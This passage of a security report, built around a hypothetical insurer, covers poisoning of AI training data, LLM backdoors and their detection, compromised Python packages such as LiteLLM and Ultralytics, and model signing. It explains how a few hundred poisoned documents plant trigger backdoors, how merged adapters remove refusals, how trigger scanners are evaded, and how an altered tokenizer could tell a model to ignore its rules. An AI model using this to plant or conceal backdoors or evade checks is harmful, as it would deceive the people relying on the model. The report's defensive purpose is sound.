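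If the previous snapshot reached an article five hours after the snapshot began, for example, the next one should also reach it after about five hours. These predictions were usually correct to within about 30 minutes. An attacker who edits the article shortly before the predicted time gets the false text into the snapshot, where it stays even if an editor soon corrects the live page.

The attacker has to time each edit carefully, because an early one may be reverted before the snapshot and a late one may miss it. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edits to calculate the best timing and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. Smaller Wikipedias are often more vulnerable because their snapshots take less time and are easier to predict.

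Nobody could realistically edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia in a day, because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks suspicious accounts. The researchers acknowledge this, and for ethical reasons they made no test edits. The estimate is more useful as the chance, about one in 15, that a single well-timed edit succeeds. An attacker who wants a few hundred poisoned articles would then need to make several thousand edits, or choose articles that few people watch.

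### Hashes, delays and who adopted them

Carlini and colleagues recommend defending against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image. The download program hashes each image it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match the published one. This removes every substituted image, but also every image that a website has resized, cropped or saved in another format for harmless reasons.

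When the researchers compared CC-3M's original images from 2018 with a new download in 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Enforcing the hashes would therefore discard 1.8 million available images, most of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays similar after small changes to an image, would keep more of them. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to match a perceptual hash, so the researchers don't consider it a real defence.

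To counter frontrunning, the researchers suggest making the snapshot harder to predict or giving editors more time. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, about 90 percent of articles would be protected (1 − 2.5/24). This assumes that the attacker doesn't keep repeating the edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. The researchers estimate that editors revert 50 percent of malicious edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so a day's delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to a fifth of what it would be after five minutes. The snapshot would be slightly older, but that seems a small drawback for training a language model.

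By the May 2024 revision of the paper, the maintainers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION datasets in the table had added hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains, but the check protects only people who switch it on.

Publishing hashes doesn't guarantee that anyone checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig already included hashes, yet of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC came out after the first version of the paper and still had no hashes. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the frontrunning problem, but the paper mentions no change to the snapshots.

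### What hashes and scanners cannot establish

As with a pinned model, a hash doesn't help if the data was already malicious when the hash was computed. This is a risk for datasets that gained hashes years after their release, because some images may have changed in between. Carlini and colleagues provided backup hashes only for datasets where they had the original data or something close to it. A signature could also identify who vouched for the data, but that person may have been deceived too.

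File scanners can detect known malware, and perhaps a dataset built to attack the program that opens it, but a poisoned letter is just text with a label. To recognise it, a scanner would have to determine whether the claim really was urgent. Even checking the labels may not be enough. Lohn describes an experiment in which researchers made almost invisible changes to pictures of frogs and left every label correct, and the resulting model mistook planes for frogs.

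Someone who reviews a sample of the data can easily miss a small number of poisoned examples. Suppose 250 of 100,000 letters are poisoned. A reviewer who reads 300 letters chosen at random has about a 53 percent chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.9975³⁰⁰), and would need to read about 1,200 for a 95 percent chance. The reviewer would then have to notice that something was wrong with a plausible letter. Searching for phrases that always occur with the same label might work better, at least for a trigger as simple as the one about the uncle.

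### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned documents in a model's training data matters much more than the percentage. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models safer because even 0.1 percent of a huge dataset is an enormous amount of text.

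The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, so the larger models also saw more clean data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each model's training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice the usual amount of clean data. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

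The poisoned documents were meant to train the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, which was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. According to Anthropic, each document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

The researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack didn't work reliably on any model with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on all four model sizes and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

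For the largest model, this is a tiny share of the data:

- Training data: 13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion tokens
- Poisoned data: 250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000 tokens
- Share: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

The same documents made up 0.0035 percent of the 600-million-parameter model's training data, about 22 times their share of the larger model's data, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean data. Ordinary text also doesn't contain the trigger, which probably helps the attacker because nothing in the clean data contradicts the rule the model learns from the poisoned documents.

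The insurer is more likely to fine-tune a model than to train one from scratch, and the same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The engineers therefore can't rely on diluting a few hundred poisoned letters by adding more good ones.

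Making a model write gibberish is a nuisance, but most attackers would want something else. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, without fine-tuning the model first. Anthropic notes that earlier studies found more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, harder to implant, and that the pattern may not hold for models with far more than 13 billion parameters.

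Nobody knows whether the backdoor would survive in a finished product. Developers train a model further to make it helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test their gibberish backdoor after such training. A different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. Earlier studies gave mixed evidence on whether backdoors survive further training.

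An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, and points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make that page longer. Carlini and colleagues show that this obstacle is sometimes small, since 250 articles are a very small part of Wikipedia. But a page that suddenly turns into random text is easy to spot, so an attacker would probably need a less conspicuous poison than the one in the experiment.

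### Attacks spread over several components

People often combine a model with parts from other uploaders, such as adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for a particular purpose. Users can merge several adapters into one model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without modifying its original weights.

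*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers merged two adapters into a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. They had trained one adapter first on common-sense questions and then on 400 examples that implanted a backdoor. The other was a harmless adapter for a useful task. The two adapters changed different parts of the network, so they hardly interfered with each other. The original model refused 98 to 99 percent of harmful test requests, but the merged model refused only 9 to 10 percent. Its scores on the useful task changed by about one percentage point or less, so checking only those scores would not have revealed the problem. An engineer would have had to test the merged model for safety, not just the original.

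*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack split between two text files. One is a wrapper, a script that prepares prompts and processes the model's answers, and the other holds settings. The wrapper changes the answers only if its hash and a hidden marker inside it match values in the settings file. Checking each file separately can miss the attack because it depends on both. The researchers tested the method with 15 models.

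This attack requires the victim to run a script that the attacker wrote. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't poison the training data or change the weights, and it has more in common with attacks that use the Python code some models need. The machine that runs the wrapper must also have a secret key, which an attacker who has only published the files would find hard to arrange.

### Looking for a backdoor in a downloaded model

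The insurer's engineers may never see the data that trained a model they download, so they may have only the model itself to search for a backdoor. Guessing the trigger is hopeless in most cases, because a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows roughly 2.4 billion two-token triggers.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search. It relies on three habits of backdoored models:

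- They tend to memorise the poisoned examples. When the researchers prompted a model with the markers from its chat template, it sometimes reproduced parts of those examples, including the trigger.
- They react to the trigger in an unusual way. The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its possible answers narrow to the one that the attacker chose.
- They often respond to an incomplete trigger. If the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, "DEPLO" may be enough.

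The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, tests pieces of it for these signs and produces a ranked list of likely triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full. Microsoft tried it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft says it may miss other kinds of backdoor and recommends using it with other defences.

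A trigger is harder to extract when it is a topic or a writing style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. This tested the idea that a model leaks its trigger, not Microsoft's complete scanner.

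In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for testing methods that search for a backdoor's trigger. The most successful method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 tests. This result overstates the method's ability, because the researchers had put the real trigger among the candidates. In one of the tests, 97 percent of random tokens also caused the bad behaviour, so ranking the trigger first meant little. Three other, more sophisticated methods never found the trigger, although they did find other text that made models misbehave.

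Some of the ToxScreen models wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, even without a special word in the prompt. A search for odd tokens is unlikely to find this, and a user might take it for an ordinary opinion. However, many of the models also changed in other detectable ways. For example, scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by up to 10 percentage points, so comparing a model with a clean version might raise suspicion even if nobody finds the trigger.

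Khilar looked for triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from to find which tokens the changes affect unusually strongly. It also needs about five harmless fine-tuned versions to establish what is normal. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" made one model agree with a user's wrong answers, and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two types of small model.

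But an attacker who knew about the method could defeat it. When Khilar trained eight models to hide the changes it detects, the backdoors worked perfectly and the method identified the wrong token every time. The method also requires the exact original model, and Stalnaker's data suggest that people on Hugging Face often don't identify that model clearly.

There may be no general way to detect a backdoor by examining a model's weights. Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient examination of the weights will reveal. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Someone who can only poison the data has to rely on the model learning the backdoor's rule in training, and Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an examiner with the weights can reconstruct any rule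 that training can learn. If Kaneko is right, the insurer has a better chance of detecting a backdoor that came from poisoned letters than one that an uploader built into a finished model.

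## Compromised Python packages in training environments

An attacker who controls one of the training program's Python packages can run code directly in that program, whereas someone who poisons claim letters depends on the model learning the backdoor. The compromised package enters at crossing 5, where the insurer's engineers install software from PyPI.

Gao and colleagues counted 305 dependencies for transformers, while no package they examined from 50 popular Linux projects had more than 150. A training run that uses transformers brings in all 305, and even a dependency that only draws progress bars can access the claim letters, the weights and the credentials.

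### torchtriton, December 2022

In 2022, PyTorch's nightly build, an experimental version with the latest changes, depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own package index. Someone uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. PyTorch explains that PyPI took precedence over PyTorch's index, so pip, Python's standard installer, fetched the PyPI package instead. Security specialists call this dependency confusion.

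The attack affected people who installed the PyTorch nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December, but not users of the stable version. The malicious program ran only when code imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default.

The program collected environment variables (settings that often contain credentials), SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It skipped files of about 100 KB or more. It sent the data out in encrypted DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses, so a firewall that blocked only web traffic would not have stopped it.

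PyTorch's account gives no download count. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Victims could not verify this, so replacing their keys was still the sensible choice.

As with the freed account names on Hugging Face, a program downloaded files from whoever held the name it was given, so the attack worked without anyone breaking into PyTorch. PyTorch switched to a dependency called pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

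### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics, the company behind recent YOLO models, publishes its source code on GitHub. An automated workflow there builds the code into a package and uploads it to PyPI. The package may contain code that isn't in the source, so an engineer who reviews the source also has to trust the workflow.

The workflow had a script-injection flaw that someone had already reported, according to Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. Such flaws arise when a workflow puts an outsider's text into a command. For example, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes attackers using the titles of proposed changes this way. At Ultralytics, the attacker poisoned the workflow's cache, a store of files that builds reuse to save time. The official build then added malicious code to the reviewed source.

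Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the malicious Ultralytics version 8.3.41 appeared on PyPI on 4 December and stayed there for about 12 hours. About three and a half hours after its removal, the workflow published another malicious version, 8.3.42, which stayed up for an hour. On 7 December, the attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly, without the workflow. Version 8.3.45 was available for about eight hours.

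Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) attribute all four malicious versions to the workflow in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*. Snyk's account is more convincing because PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) says the attacker also obtained the project's API token, a long-lasting password for uploading packages. Ultralytics had not replaced its old tokens.

The compromised Ultralytics package downloaded a cryptocurrency miner and isn't reported to have stolen data. Ultralytics had been downloaded almost 60 million times by then, but that total covers its whole history and doesn't show how many people got the miner.

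Users helped expose the attack. Gooding's *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (2024) reports that people noticed that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and that one user saw their processor running at 100 percent. A program that quietly copied credentials would not have used enough processing power to be noticed this way.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

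LiteLLM lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface. Other AI packages depend on it, so it can end up on a training machine without anyone choosing to install it, even though it isn't a training tool. Its March compromise is the best documented of 2026, because both PyPI and the maintainers published detailed accounts.

The attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran during its builds. LiteLLM's maintainers believe this gave the attackers the project's publishing credentials. As in the Codecov incident, a tool meant to check the software could also read the build's secrets. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, without changing the source on GitHub.

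According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, and credentials for cloud services and Kubernetes clusters. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In the first compromised version, it ran when a program imported part of the package. Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) warned that installing the second version was enough to trigger it.

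The two accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's own download figures support the longer time:

- Malicious downloads: more than 119,000
- Rate over 40 minutes: 119,000 ÷ 40 ≈ 3,000 a minute
- Rate over 152 minutes: 119,000 ÷ 152 ≈ 780 a minute
- Usual rate for all versions of LiteLLM: about 1,700 a minute

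The shorter time would mean that downloads had suddenly risen far above normal. With the longer time, slightly under half of all installations fetched the malicious versions. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 percent of installations were unpinned and took the latest version.

Download counts, including the 119,000 here, don't measure the number of victims. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a later estimate that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. The thieves may be able to use some of those credentials to publish other packages. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as each compromised package yields more credentials.

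LiteLLM's maintainers replaced their credentials and hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. They also compared every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with its source on GitHub and found no tampering.

On 30 April, attackers then published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a training framework that Hopper (2026) says averages 311,000 downloads a day. The malware ran when a program imported the package. The security company Socket flagged it within 18 minutes, but the maintainers' advisory, *PYSEC-2026-508* (OSV, 2026), still gave no cause for the compromise when they last updated it on 12 May. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, reports that in November hijackers also published, within about half an hour, two malicious versions of a Microsoft package for building AI agents.

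### A second LiteLLM compromise, through the official build

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a new build system with isolated environments. It also adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that gives a project's build a short-lived token for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal. But LiteLLM said that on 21 October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

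*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes how this happened. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool that runs AI agents. The company removed the file but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and steal a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports three stolen GitHub tokens in total.

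The attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious LiteLLM release and to approve it, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran* (Zanki, 2026) found that workflows that steal secrets had run in LiteLLM's repository 11 days earlier, so LiteLLM might have caught the intrusion sooner.

The compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, based on the times in Cornelißen's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). Martin cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

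### What a package can do to a model

All these packages either stole credentials or mined cryptocurrency, which a company can detect by watching its network traffic. Gao and colleagues use short code examples to show how one compromised dependency could instead tamper with the model, by changing other parts of a running program:

- **The model's main function.** The altered function returns the attacker's chosen answer if a few pixels of an image have secret values. Otherwise it returns the real answer.
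- **The tokenizer.** The altered version adds a sentence to every prompt telling the model to ignore its rules if the user mentions a magic word. Filters that check the user's message miss it, as they do with an altered chat template.
- **Image resizing.** The program asks for a safe method of shrinking images but gets an unsafe one, which lets an attacker craft a picture that looks different to the model than to a person.
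- **A calculation that defences rely on.** Some systems look for model theft by checking for queries that leave the model almost undecided. The altered calculation makes the model look more certain, without changing its answer.

A package could also leak a model's weights by hiding them in the last bit of each colour value in the images the model generates. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it can hold 3 × 256 × 256 bits, or about 24 KB. A model with one billion 16-bit weights takes up 2 GB, so the attacker would need about 81,000 images. This is slow, but the network traffic would not look unusual.

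Gao and colleagues report no success rates for these attacks. The examples show that Python allows the changes, which is enough to support the claim about access, but they don't show how often an attacker could get such code past a maintainer's review.

The examples also change a model while it is answering questions rather than during training, so removing the package and restarting the program would end the harm. During training, the same access would let a package swap labels or edit the weights just before the program saves them. The saved model would keep the damage after the package was gone, like a model backdoored through poisoned data. This follows from how Python works, but Gao and colleagues did not test it.

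That possibility matters for cleaning up after an attack. The PyTorch Lightning advisory tells users to replace their credentials and rebuild affected systems, but doesn't mention models trained with the malicious versions. Nothing suggests that this malware altered those models, but a cautious company would retrain them, or at least compare them with earlier copies.

To see whether developers discuss such risks, Gao and colleagues used two language models to search 549,635 issues and proposed changes from 50 popular machine-learning projects. The share that mentioned a supply-chain safeguard was 3.06 percent for transformers, 1.40 percent for PyTorch and 0.87 percent for Keras. These figures are probably too high, because a manual check found that about a fifth of the flagged discussions were irrelevant. Popular Linux projects had a similar range.

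Version pinning was the most widely discussed remedy, mainly because developers wanted reproducible results. Only six projects had at least ten discussions about isolating code. None had that many about registering package names before attackers do, although PyTorch had used this remedy after the torchtriton attack.

### What each defence would have changed

The table applies four common defences to the three main incidents.

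| Defence | torchtriton, 2022 | Ultralytics, 2024 | LiteLLM, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Rejects the impostor if the lock file predates it | Protects users who didn't update during the attack | Protects users who didn't update during the attack |
| Controlled package index | Stops it if pip looks nowhere else | Stops it if new versions wait for approval | Stops it if new versions wait for approval |
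| Publishing without long-lived tokens | No effect | Stops the two direct uploads, but not the two from the workflow | Stops the direct uploads |
| No outbound network or broad credentials | Prevents the theft if the block includes DNS | Prevents the download of the miner | Prevents the theft |

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. PyPI warns that the common command pip freeze records only versions, which an impostor could copy. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a packaged copy of the software) was safe in March because it used pinned dependencies. But in October, the attackers replaced the image with their own build. Cornelißen reports that labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images, so users needed to pin the image by its hash as well.

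Hashes don't help someone who creates or updates a lock file while a malicious version is online. PyPI therefore recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages less than, for example, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have blocked every malicious version of Ultralytics and LiteLLM. It might not have been enough for torchtriton, which went unnoticed for up to five days. Cooldowns also delay security fixes, so engineers need a way to let urgent ones through.

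A three-day cooldown should help most people who use it, even if everybody does. Fewer users would then notice an attack early, but automated scanners can detect one before it has any victims, as Socket showed with PyTorch Lightning.

With a controlled index, the insurer would keep its own copies of approved packages, and its training machines could install nothing else. The index has to replace PyPI in the installer's settings, because the torchtriton confusion arose from using a second index alongside PyPI. An index that automatically copies each new release would pass on a compromised one like LiteLLM's within minutes. Someone therefore has to approve updates, which is a lot of work for 305 dependencies, although a cooldown can do part of it.

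The insurer can't decide how other people publish their packages. When maintainers stop using long-lived tokens, attackers have to go through the official build, which leaves more traces and gives reviewers a chance to object. Security then depends heavily on the GitHub accounts behind that build, as LiteLLM's October release shows. PyPI recommends requiring a person to approve each release, but that fails if the attacker can approve it too.

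Limiting what the training job can access is the defence most fully under the insurer's control, and it works however the malicious code got in. The engineers could install packages on a machine that has internet access but no secrets, then train on one that has the claim letters but no internet access. Malware would then have nothing to steal during installation and no way to send data out during training. The job would need only a short-lived credential to read its own dataset and save its own model.

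These limits also have to cover the cloud's metadata service. The October malware requested credentials from it, as the agents inside Hugging Face had done in July. LiteLLM needs network access to contact model providers, but a company could restrict it to those providers' addresses.

None of this would stop a package that quietly altered the insurer's model, since the job must be able to write the finished weights. Gao and colleagues suggest searching the source code of every dependency for attempts to overwrite another package's functions. They consider checks inside the running program infeasible, because a malicious package could alter those too. A source search might still miss the attack in *(A)iSpy* (2026), where a package advertised as making models faster registers as an official extension of the machine-learning software. Engineers would expect such a package to change how the model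 runs.

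## Model signing and provenance records

When LiteLLM's maintainers searched their old releases for tampering, they could compare each package with its source code on GitHub. A model's weights have no readable source to compare them with, so people who download a model usually have to trust the publisher's account of what it is and how it was made.

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that attackers already exploit weaknesses in the machine-learning supply chain, for instance by replacing a model with malware. They propose that publishers sign their models cryptographically and commit to a fixed record of their training data, so that publishers can later prove facts about that data.

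Meiklejohn and colleagues' proposal for signing models aims to detect tampering rather than prevent it, an idea borrowed from web security. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The attack led to public logs of every certificate, which website owners can check for certificates they never requested. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, uses similar logs, and the proposal adapts it for models. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge the objections that machine-learning tools change too fast for this and that signing costs too much. In response, they propose building signing into the model hubs first and leaving the many libraries that load models unchanged.

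### How a publisher signs a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for model signatures in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works with any type of model file. With Sigstore, the process goes as follows:

1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
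2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can create it.
4. It records the signature in a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.
5. The publisher uploads the model with a separate file that contains the manifest and signature.
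6. Before loading the model, the user's verification program checks the signature and the proof that it is in the log. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

A publisher can sign with a permanent private key, in which case the log is optional, or use "keyless" signing, which creates a new key each time. In keyless signing, the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to the new key. The certificate typically lasts about ten minutes, after which the publisher no longer needs the key. Users can still verify the signature years later because the log shows that the publisher made it while the certificate was valid.

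The log also helps publishers. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who signs a model in the company's name. The employee can't do this secretly, but the company will notice only if someone watches the log.

### An example with one changed file

Suppose the insurer signs and publishes its claims model, and then an intruder with access to the hub's storage adds a sentence to the model's chat template. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

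| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 4be1… | 4be1… |
| model.safetensors | a07c… | a07c… |
| tokenizer.json | 93d5… | 93d5… |
| chat_template.jinja | 1f68… | **c2b0…** |

Verification fails, even though the weights are intact. The intruder could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the insurer's signature would no longer match the manifest.

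The intruder could also sign the new manifest with their own account. That signature would be valid but would name the wrong signer, so users have to specify the signer they expect when they verify the model. For example, the verification command that IBM gives for its Granite models includes the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

Finally, the intruder could delete the signature and hope that nobody notices. This would often work today because most models are unsigned. Verification prevents it only if the user's program refuses unsigned models.

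The example also depends on the insurer having signed the template. Arif and colleagues note that developers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, but not templates and settings. Their attack hides in a script and a settings file, so such a signature does not detect it. Signing and verifying the whole release would stop the attack, but they say this is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates and settings as files to edit.

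### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular signer signed these exact files, but not that the signer is honest, the training data was clean or the code is safe to run.

Signing can prevent compromises caused by changes made after the publisher signs a model. Google (2025) says it could prevent most of the compromises in its diagram of a model's supply chain. But if poisoned letters have given the model a backdoor, or a malicious package has edited its weights during training, the publisher will sign the damaged model in good faith. In the second LiteLLM compromise, on 21 October 2026, the project's own pipeline similarly signed the malicious version 1.107.0. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), an intelligence agency, warns that hashes and signatures don't reveal changes made to a dataset before publication.

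Unlike pinning, a signature lets engineers recognise a new version from the same publisher without knowing its hash in advance. It could also expose a stranger who has taken over a freed model name, if the expected signer is, for example, an email address at the original company. If the expected signer is just an account name on the hub, the stranger might have taken that over too.

### Records of how a model was made

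Two other kinds of record cover what happened before the signature. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how a file was produced. For example, it might link a model's hash to the base model, dataset and training program used to produce it. An AI bill of materials lists the components of an AI system, including its models, datasets and software. In a GitHub issue about combining these records, ralphbean points out that all of them can use the same signed format.

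| Record | What it states | Who would produce it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model signature | Who signed these files | The publisher, or the hub during upload | The files' hashes and the signer's identity |
| Provenance attestation | Which inputs and steps produced the model | Ideally the system that ran the training | Who made the statement, and whether it refers to this model |
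| AI bill of materials | What the system contains | The developer, or someone else who examines the system | The hashes of any components they can obtain |

Ideally, the training system writes the attestation automatically, because a person filling it in later might forget something or leave it out on purpose. The insurer's system could record the hashes of the base model, the claim letters and every Python package. If one of those packages later turned out to be malicious, the engineers could look up which models they had trained with it.

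Bills of materials are less strict. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for them in seven groups: the bill itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entry for a model should include its producer, version, hash and licence, and any earlier model it was fine-tuned from.

The person who writes a bill of materials doesn't have to be the model's producer. If the producer gives no version, for instance, the writer should enter "unknown". A bill of materials can therefore be accurate and carry a valid signature but still have important gaps.

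In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that CycloneDX and SPDX, the two common formats for bills of materials, record a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. The draft proposes signed records for every stage from the training data to the model's answers. *TAIBOM* (2025) also proposes a more trustworthy bill of materials, partly because developers often assemble datasets from several sources.

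### Proving facts about private training data

The insurer couldn't publish its customers' letters for others to check. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that it could instead publish a commitment, one short value computed from the whole list of training items. The insurer could later prove that a particular letter was or wasn't on the list without revealing the others. When they tested the method on a list of 100 million items, computing the commitment took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds.

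But the insurer could leave out letters it used, and the proofs would still be valid for the incomplete list. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest several remedies. A regulator could inspect the data in private, special hardware could create the commitment during training, or the trainer could publish a cryptographic proof of the whole training run, though nobody has yet made such proofs practical for large models.

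### Rebuilding a model to check it

An outsider can sometimes rebuild an ordinary program from its source and check that the result is identical to the published version. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that this works for more than 96 percent of packages in Debian, a version of Linux. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends the same approach for models. However, few outsiders could afford to repeat the training of a large model, and they might not get the same weights if they did.

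Quantization, which shrinks a finished model, should be much easier to repeat. It also needs checking, because the developer's signature covers the original weights but not the smaller version that most people run at home. The volunteer who made that version could sign it, but the signature wouldn't prove that it was a faithful copy.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything an outsider would need to rebuild the file exactly. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148, but no repository fully described the software environment, such as the compiler and its settings. The GGUF format has no field for this information.

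The researchers then tried to rebuild models from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. With only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the common four-bit files they tried. They then supplied two missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision used for each tensor. With these details, they reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly on x86 processors, the type in most PCs, and five on ARM processors.

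The result of zero out of 198 therefore mainly reflects poor record-keeping. One compiler setting made the output identical on every platform the researchers tested, with almost no loss of quality, but llama.cpp doesn't use it by default.

If honest rebuilds always produce the same file, any difference means that something is wrong, but if they vary, an attacker can hide changes among the normal differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that changes to about 0.2 percent of the weights could go unnoticed this way, and one carefully targeted edit also evaded their statistical tests. Even an exact match shows only that the volunteer converted the model faithfully, so the rebuilt file could still contain a backdoor from the original weights.

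### Who signs and who checks

Several large publishers now sign models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all of its Command models on Hugging Face. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

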